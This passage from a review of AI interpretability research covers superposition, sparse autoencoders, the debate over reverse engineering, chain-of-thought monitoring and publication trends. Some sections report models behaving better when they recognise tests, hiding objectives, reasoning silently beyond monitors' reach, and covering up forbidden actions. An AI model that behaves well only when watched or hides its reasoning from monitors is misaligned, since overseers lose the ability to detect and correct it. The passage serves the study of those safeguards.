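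| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | One technique among many within three broad areas |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Poor understanding of models' inner workings makes risks harder to manage |

Interpretability appears more often in the later lists, but its rank did not rise steadily. The positions are also hard to compare. Ji and colleagues list properties that a system should have, including interpretability, robustness and ethical behaviour, while Anwar and colleagues list things that researchers cannot yet do. Critch and Krueger's numbering follows the structure of their report, so the first item is not necessarily the most important.

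The omission in 2021 was deliberate. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post of December 2025, one of the 2021 paper's authors wrote that he had left interpretability out because he was sceptical of the mechanistic kind. Since he had considered including it, the omission is better evidence of his priorities than an oversight would be. Specialists have also published their own list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from several companies and universities. The list is evidence of how organised the field had become, but its contributors did not have to weigh interpretability against other safety work.

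Interpretability did less well when a wider group ranked research areas. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas for importance and for the chance of progress. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, tests for dangerous knowledge and deception, and the monitoring of AI agents all ranked near the top. Small differences in rank mean little, because there were about twice as many areas as respondents. But the specialists evidently put much of their hope in monitoring and testing what models do, which does not require a full explanation of how they do it.

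### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability starts from a network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for a particular input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature as any interpretable property that the network encodes in its activations. In an image network, a feature might be the presence of a curve. Features linked by weights form a circuit, which computes something more complicated. Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detected cars by combining a detector for windows near the top with one for wheels near the bottom.

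Unlike a saliency map, a circuit describes how the network uses the wheels, and researchers can test that description. If they switch off the wheel detector, the car detector should respond less to cars.

Finding a circuit is easiest when each neuron represents one feature, but many neurons seem to represent several. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Craven had described the same problem in much smaller networks in 1996.

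A leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, a particular pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and must keep track of cats, cars and books. It could use these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Book | −0.50 | −0.87 |

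To check for a feature, later layers multiply each neuron's output by that neuron's number in the feature's row, add the results and treat a negative total as zero. For a picture of a car, the total is about 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the other two objects, so the network detects only the car. But neuron 1's output changes for all three objects, so someone who studied only that neuron would struggle to say what it is for.

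If a cat and a car appear together, however, the patterns add up to 0.50 and 0.87, and the network detects each at half strength. If all three objects appear, the patterns cancel out, and the network responds as it would to an empty picture. Superposition therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. Most of the things a language model has learned about are absent from any given sentence, so a large model could store a great many features this way. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do learn such arrangements when features are rare.

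### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features are directions, researchers can try to recover them with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and a sparse one can use only a few of its units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will then represent one feature.

The autoencoder takes the list of activations x and calculates a strength for each candidate feature:

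f = max(0, Wx + b)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training chooses the numbers in W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with each feature in use, and λ controls its strength. In the example with cats, cars and books, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three rows of the table. For a picture of a car, it would then switch on one feature and leave the other two at zero.

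The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a feature's true strength is 1 and its direction has length 1. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, this gives a strength of 0.9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this error in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the choice of which features are present from the estimate of their strength.

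Training does not label the features, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common. They can test the guess by raising or lowering the feature's activation and watching how the model's output changes.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Adly Templeton and colleagues, describes three autoencoders trained on activations from one middle layer of the model, the largest with 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

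One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This specific effect is good evidence that the feature was related to the bridge and that the model used it. Finding only that texts about the bridge activated the feature would have been much weaker evidence.

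The account was far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a large sample of text. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A developer could therefore search all 34 million features and still miss a serious fault, such as an intention to deceive.

Later tests cast doubt on whether good reconstruction shows that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

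In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Adebayo and colleagues began this line of argument in 2018 with saliency maps, and the 2025 paper extends it even to some methods that test causes by changing the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

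### Two communities studying language models

When mechanistic researchers turned to language models, specialists in language processing had already been studying their internals for years. One of the specialists' main methods was the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations.

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how the two groups grew apart. The mechanistic group began with image models and published much of its early work on blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that some language specialists complained that the group was rediscovering methods they already had. Its members replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight.

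Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic" in technical and cultural senses. In the strictest technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it identifies the causes of a model's behaviour, while a looser technical sense includes any study of the model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, the word describes work by members of a particular community, many of whom came to the subject through concern about AI safety. In that sense, the same experiment with a probe could be mechanistic or not depending on who ran it.

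Because of the split, a researcher who followed only one group could repeat the other's work or miss its warnings. The split also makes it hard to judge claims of novelty. Sparse autoencoders later did badly in comparisons with probes, a simpler method.

### Amodei's race

Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for developing interpretability quickly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people to know so little about how they work. He suggested that interpretability might need five to ten years to mature, so models might become that capable before researchers could understand them. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably through interpretability by 2027.

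Amodei argued that other methods could not settle whether a model might deceive people or seek power. A model may behave well in tests because it is well-behaved or because it has learned to pass them. He wanted something like a brain scan, which doctors use to find conditions that talking to the patient would miss. He also mentioned the older reason for wanting explanations, which is that opacity keeps AI from being used for things like mortgage decisions, where the law requires reasons.

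As evidence of progress, he cited an exercise in which one group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. This shows that audits can work, but not how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

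The weakest part of Amodei's case is the step from urgency to feasibility. A reliable scan would be extremely valuable if powerful models arrive soon and their faults are hard to see, but that does not mean one can be built in time.

### The case against reverse engineering

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott disputed that step a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argued that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour often cannot be reduced to a few simple mechanisms. They doubted that anyone could compress a language model, which may occupy a terabyte of memory, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also described earlier methods, including saliency maps, that had raised great hopes and then disappointed.

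They recommended working from the top down, by looking for patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty and adjusting them without explaining every neuron. Hendrycks had helped to develop this approach, so he was arguing for his own line of research as well as against another.

Their comparison with the weather supports only the conclusion that complexity rules out a short and complete explanation, which Thrun had already doubted for his networks in 1995. Meteorologists cannot follow every molecule of air, but they understand pressure and temperature well enough to forecast storms. A partial explanation of an AI system might likewise reveal dangerous faults, and developers can test whether it does.

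### How the sparse autoencoders did on a practical task

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect when someone was asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a real advance, they should help with a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

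The standard method is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The team thought a classifier using only a few features from a sparse autoencoder might work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others of different kinds.

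- The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier using a single feature could not even fit the training examples.
- A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. The cause is uncertain, but the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case there was no such feature for the autoencoder to learn.

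The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended with a bracket. LIME had similarly revealed that a classifier relied on message headers. The team cleaned up the data, which also improved the linear probe and made it harder for the autoencoders to outperform the probe. The team thought it could probably have found the differences by other means, given more time.

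Smith and colleagues recognised that one task would be weak evidence against a general method. They gave more weight to the lack of convincing successes elsewhere, despite much work by many people. They reduced their research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them, but kept using them to investigate puzzling behaviour.

### A more practical approach at Google DeepMind

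In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to working on problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works at DeepMind, had told the interviewer Rob Wiblin earlier that year that interpretability's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

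The team had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and concluded that it had learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful. An error of zero would be excellent, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error helped. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and trying the simplest method first.

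Its main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved especially well when it did. Lindsey's team found a direction for awareness of being tested by calculating the difference between the activations produced by a pair of contrasting prompts. When the researchers subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

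This is one of the strongest practical results in the field, because reading the model's answers alone would have misled developers. It required very little understanding of how the model works, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. The 8% figure needs some caution, however, because changing a model's activations can have side effects, and DeepMind describes ruling these out as a central problem for such work.

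Google DeepMind's team also lowered its standard of proof. It wrote in a companion post that interpretability is good at suggesting what drove a model's behaviour, but weak at explaining it completely or precisely. Interpretability is therefore better suited to showing that a model deceived somebody once than to proving that it never will. Developers who want to know whether a released model is safe need the second kind of proof more, so the change leaves Amodei's original problem unsolved.

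One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. The post allows some curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers limit the time and eventually check their findings against a task. It also says that ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several.

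### Whether neurons were the problem

Sparse autoencoders make sense only if networks are tangled in the way that superposition describes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on early circuits and is now at the company Goodfire, disputes that they are. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable as they are, and that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence.

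In the image network that persuaded many people of superposition, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed to make sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design. After making ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found that 99 to 100% of neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He tentatively estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from China, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable.

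Many neurons look confusing, he argues, because they gain related uses over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

If Cammarata is right, researchers who trained sparse autoencoders often tried to untangle something that was not tangled, and they could study networks directly. But this depends heavily on what counts as one job, and he warns that the percentages change with the threshold. Judging neurons by whether their behaviour has a sensible story is also risky, because people are good at finding stories. Testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying nonsense, malicious requests and patterns that the model has never seen. A useful explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than somebody could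 by just reading the prompt, which is a fair standard for safety work because unfamiliar cases matter most there.

### Written reasoning as a rival source of evidence

While these disputes went on, developers gained a much easier way to look for hidden faults. Around the end of 2024, companies began to release models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, or have another model read it, without knowing anything about activations.

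*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the chain of thought a unique opportunity for safety, because developers can look in it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Researchers from competing companies, as well as from universities and non-profit organisations, wrote the paper. It warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

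Earlier experiments had shown that a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, but DeepMind's team still found the reasoning surprisingly faithful, especially on the most complex tasks. A developer also has an easier job than a bank explaining a refusal, because the bank needs an accurate account of every decision, while the developer benefits whenever the reasoning reveals misbehavior.

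The rise of reasoning models also made classic mechanistic methods less useful. Those methods mostly explain one pass through the network, which produces a single piece of text. A reasoning model may make thousands of passes before it answers, and each pass depends on earlier text that the model selected partly at random.

Researchers therefore started to study the model's written reasoning. In one method that DeepMind describes, they have the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If it reaches the right answer 40 times in the first case and 85 in the second, the sentence evidently mattered, whatever was going on in the neurons. The method can also show when a convincing step had no effect on the answer.

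### Why written reasoning may become less informative

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models still had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. This was encouraging because a model that cannot control its written reasoning is less able to hide anything.

The outlook had worsened by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied models' abilities to solve problems without writing any reasoning and to control what their reasoning contains, either of which could make written reasoning less useful.

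A model's ability to reason without writing it down improves along with pretraining, the long initial stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at unwritten reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes.

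They call these abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as their intelligence increases. The finding about perplexity is more troubling for developers, because a company can avoid a training method that damages written reasoning, but pretraining is meant to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all leading companies to publish their figures.

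Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning R reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model approves half of all loans, a reader who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets her predict each decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning removed about 0.53 bits.

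The training improved monitoring in all three kinds of model whose reasoning had become less informative, and also in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it does not directly teach a model to get favourable ones. But reasoning can help a reader predict an answer while omitting some of what led to it. For example, an applicant's postcode could affect both the decision and the tone of the reasoning, and a reader could then predict the decision from the tone without learning about the postcode.

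### Anthropic's change of priorities

Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from its long-held main aim of understanding neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had pursued this aim by breaking networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that it expects to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

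Written reasoning had made interpretability look less necessary, but models are expected to write out less of their reasoning. This is one reason interpretability is becoming more urgent again, though in a more modest form than complete reverse engineering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If models put less of their reasoning into words, developers will have to get more of their evidence from activations.

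*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating activations into ordinary language. Two copies of a language model are trained together. The first turns a list of activations into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The information has to pass through readable text, rather than through a small number of features as in a sparse autoencoder.

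During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They had to confirm their case studies with other methods because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could help the second model rebuild the activations and still mislead a reader. The method also brings back an old difficulty, since people believe a fluent sentence about a model's state more easily than a list of numbers.

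Lindsey says that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses on working systems, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. With about a year left, they are still some way short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

The other main reason for the change is that AI systems have begun to misbehave outside tests. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances influenced it. Anthropic also wants to explain the causes to the public. Research that began as a way for developers to check their own models therefore now has an audience outside the company. Few people in that audience will be able to check the findings.

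## What publication counts show about the field's priorities

Estimates of the number of papers on explainable AI differ widely, largely because researchers searched different sources and used different rules for what to include. Berkouk and colleagues found more than 15,000 since 2016 in one database, and Suh and colleagues found 18,254. Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*.

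All the counts show fast growth. It is harder to tell whether explainability has become a larger share of AI research, because AI research has also grown and authors have changed the words they use for the subject.

### How Jacovi found 5,199 papers

Alon Jacovi, who had earlier led the work that defined trust in terms of contracts, gathered papers up to the end of 2022. He first searched the titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for 20 keywords such as "explainability", "saliency" and "xai". A single keyword could match an irrelevant paper ("Xai" is also a personal name), so he required two. In a random sample of 100 papers found this way, 99 were relevant. He then added papers by other routes.

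| Step | Papers added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Search for papers with at least two keywords | 3,101 | 3,101 |
| Add papers from lists that other researchers had compiled | 766 | 3,867 |
| Choose by hand from the 2,000 papers that the collection cited most | 648 | 4,515 |
| Follow citations in both directions, again requiring two keywords | 709 | 5,224 |
| Remove mistakes | −25 | 5,199 |

The second and third steps added 1,414 papers, more than a quarter of the collection, because a person had judged them relevant. Many of these would probably have failed the keyword test, but they were easy to find because each was on somebody's list or often cited. A little-known paper that didn't use the keywords had almost no way into the collection. Jacovi therefore warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the field's own terms.

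Most of the papers are in computer science, so it determines the overall growth. Outside computer science, the literature grew fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and the number of medical papers grew exponentially. Some of the growth in medicine may come from researchers adopting the keywords for work they already did, but papers by authors from two or more fields also became more common.

The citations suggest that these fields play different roles. Medical papers on explainability cite computer science much more than computer scientists cite them, which fits a field that mostly applies existing methods. Computer scientists cite psychology papers more than those papers cite computer science. Computer scientists cite little legal work, and 44% of their citations to legal papers went to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*.

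### Papers at twelve conferences

Nauta and colleagues used a narrower search and checked the results by hand. They searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 results, including 112 workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces. Of the remaining 494 papers, only 361, or less than three-quarters, introduced, applied or tested a method for explaining a machine learning model. A keyword search can therefore include irrelevant papers as well as miss relevant ones.

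One survey found 5 relevant papers from 2014 and 3 from 2015. The number then rose steadily from 2016, with a large jump in 2018. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had the most. Growth was exponential at some conferences but not overall, although an earlier survey had reported exponential growth for the field.

Jacovi's collection also shows a spurt in 2018, at least outside computer science. The two searches had different rules and covered different papers, so their agreement is better evidence of a real increase than either result alone.

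### Counting exact phrases

The most quoted figures simply count the publications each year that contain a particular phrase. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran such searches in 2025. Their charts use the Scopus database, but the yearly figures in their text come from another, Web of Science.

| Phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
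| "Interpretable machine learning" | not given | not given | 960 |
| "Trustworthy artificial intelligence" | not given | 58 | 76 |
| "Interpretable artificial intelligence" | not given | 51 | 64 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

Publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" grew by 36% in 2023 and 54% in 2024. Publications on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024.

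Publication counts depend heavily on the search phrase. In 2024, "interpretable machine learning" had fifteen times as many publications as "interpretable artificial intelligence", though few researchers would call these different subjects. Searching only for the second phrase would suggest that interpretability had about 3% as many publications as explainability, while searching for the first would suggest about half as many.

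"Mechanistic interpretability" had about 1.2% as many publications as explainable AI (23 against 1,963). That seems too low for 2024, when Anthropic extracted millions of features from a commercial model and Google DeepMind had a team working on sparse autoencoders. The main reason is that research databases do not index the blogs and forums where much of this work appears. Anthropic, for example, published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet on its own website. The core collection of Web of Science also leaves out preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. Some researchers who study the insides of networks, such as those who use probes, do not call their work mechanistic.

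The figure of 23 is rough even for Web of Science. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that a search for the same phrase in April 2025 returned 24 papers, apparently for all years, but the yearly counts they retrieved in May total 35 for 2022 to 2024 alone.

A more recent count also suggests that 23 is much too low. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at just three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. If "before" means 2024, those venues had about 27 papers that year, more than the phrase search found in all of Web of Science. The paper suggests that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but this extrapolates from a short period of very fast growth.

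### Did "explainable" overtake "interpretable"?

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus for publications from 2014 to 2025 that combined "machine learning" with "interpretable" or with "explainable". They write in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that "explainable" has appeared in more of these publications since 2022.

Their figures do not clearly support the claim that "explainable" has been ahead since 2022. They report 8,097 publications for "interpretable" in 2025 and 7,767 for "interpretability", and describe "interpretable" as the fastest-growing combination. If "explainable" were ahead, it should have had more than 8,097 publications and probably the fastest growth, but they give no number for it. They may have attached one of the figures to the wrong word. In the Web of Science figures, "explainable artificial intelligence" had about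 twice as many publications as "interpretable machine learning" in 2024, so "explainable" was ahead by then on at least one comparison, but the 2022 date is much less certain.

The Scopus totals are also many times larger than the Web of Science ones, partly because Palar and colleagues accepted any publication with both terms in its title, abstract or keywords. An engineering paper that predicts the strength of concrete and calls its model interpretable would count.

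Even if "explainable" did overtake "interpretable", the change could be one of fashion, because many authors treat the words as synonyms. It does not show that researchers moved from intrinsically interpretable models towards post-hoc explanations.

### Explainability's share of AI research

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual collection of statistics, counted about 243,000 English-language AI publications in 2023, up 19.7% from the year before. That implies about 203,000 in 2022. The next edition, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives about 258,000 for 2024.

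Web of Science listed 46 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" for every 10,000 AI publications in 2022, 52 in 2023 and 76 in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the number of explainability publications rose by 110% and the number of AI publications by 27%, so explainability's share rose by about 65%.

The level of this share means little, because the two numbers come from different databases. Stanford HAI counted only publications labeled as computer science in its database, and included tens of thousands of preprints. The phrase search also covered medical and engineering journals. The trend is more reliable than the level, but the share could still rise because hospital researchers published more studies that run SHAP on a model, even if no AI researcher gave explainability a higher priority.

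A change in vocabulary could also account for part of the rise, because a phrase search finds only the papers that use the phrase. To account for all of the 65% rise in share, the proportion of explainability papers using the words "explainable artificial intelligence" would have had to grow from, say, 40% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. A change that large in two years seems unlikely, since the name was already well established by 2022.

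### Work that the new words miss

Over longer periods, the vocabulary changed so much that the counts are close to useless. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found one work in each of 2004, 2005 and 2006, around when researchers coined the term, then two in 2017 and 22 in 2018. By the end of 2017, when these counts suggest that the field barely existed, researchers had already published its most widely used methods, including saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

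Broader searches also miss older work. The research on extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s was about explaining them, but Thrun's paper, Craven and Shavlik's paper on TREPAN and the standard survey of 1995 all have "extracting" in their titles and no word beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Nauta and colleagues would have missed all three with their title search. They acknowledge that their low counts for 2014 and 2015 may partly reflect terms that were not yet in use.

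The rise in publications using the phrase "interpretable machine learning", from 4 to 960, greatly overstates the growth of the research, because some of the 960 continue work that already existed in 2014 under other names. The phrase did spread much faster than AI research as a whole, since the total number of AI publications grew about two and a half times between 2013 and 2024.

### The leading conferences up to 2025

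Stanford HAI also counts papers on responsible AI at six conferences, four on AI in general and two on ethics and fairness. It sorts these papers by keyword into four topics, one of which combines transparency with explainability. A paper can belong to more than one topic. The 2025 edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, supplies the earliest figures, and the last column below is calculated from both editions.

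| Year | Transparency and explainability | Security and safety | Fairness and bias | All responsible AI | Transparency and explainability as share of responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89 | 162 | 57 | 329 | 27% |
| 2020 | 134 | 168 | 98 | 489 | 27% |
| 2021 | 189 | 215 | 150 | 644 | 29% |
| 2022 | 231 | 285 | 169 | 696 | 33% |
| 2023 | 393 | 276 | 212 | 992 | 40% |
| 2024 | 355 | 521 | 408 | 1,278 | 28% |
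| 2025 | 405 | 641 | 462 | 1,521 | 27% |

The number of papers on transparency and explainability more than quadrupled from 2019 to 2025, but their share of responsible AI papers was the same in both years. That share peaked in 2023, when transparency and explainability was the largest of the four responsible AI topics. By 2025, both safety and fairness had overtaken it.

Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a proportion Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. If that is right, and if the general conferences have the same mix of topics as all six together, transparency and explainability accounted for roughly 2% of their papers in both 2019 and 2025. The yearly figures are erratic. Between 2023 and 2024, responsible AI fell from 13.8% to 9.0% of papers at NeurIPS but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML, another large conference. Such abrupt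 changes are probably partly due to the keywords, so the peak in 2023 may be partly an artefact.

Explainability's share of publications is flat in the conference counts but rising in the Web of Science counts. Both could be accurate if explainability spread mainly through journals and applied fields such as medicine, as Jacovi's collection suggests, while its share held steady at the conferences where AI researchers present new methods.

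Some researchers may also have changed their labels again. A study that looks inside a language model for signs of deception might have been labeled interpretability in 2021 and safety in 2025. If its abstract no longer uses the older words, a keyword count would record a loss for explainability and a gain for safety. The 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 equal about a quarter of the 405 on transparency and explainability, so how they are classified could change the counts substantially.

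Full counts for 2026 may not be available until mid-2027, because databases can take that long to record a year's publications. The conferences are still growing quickly. ICLR (2026), one of the four general conferences, accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 in 2025. Explainability would have needed 45% more papers there to keep its share. Across the six conferences, the number of explainability papers grew by 14% in 2025.
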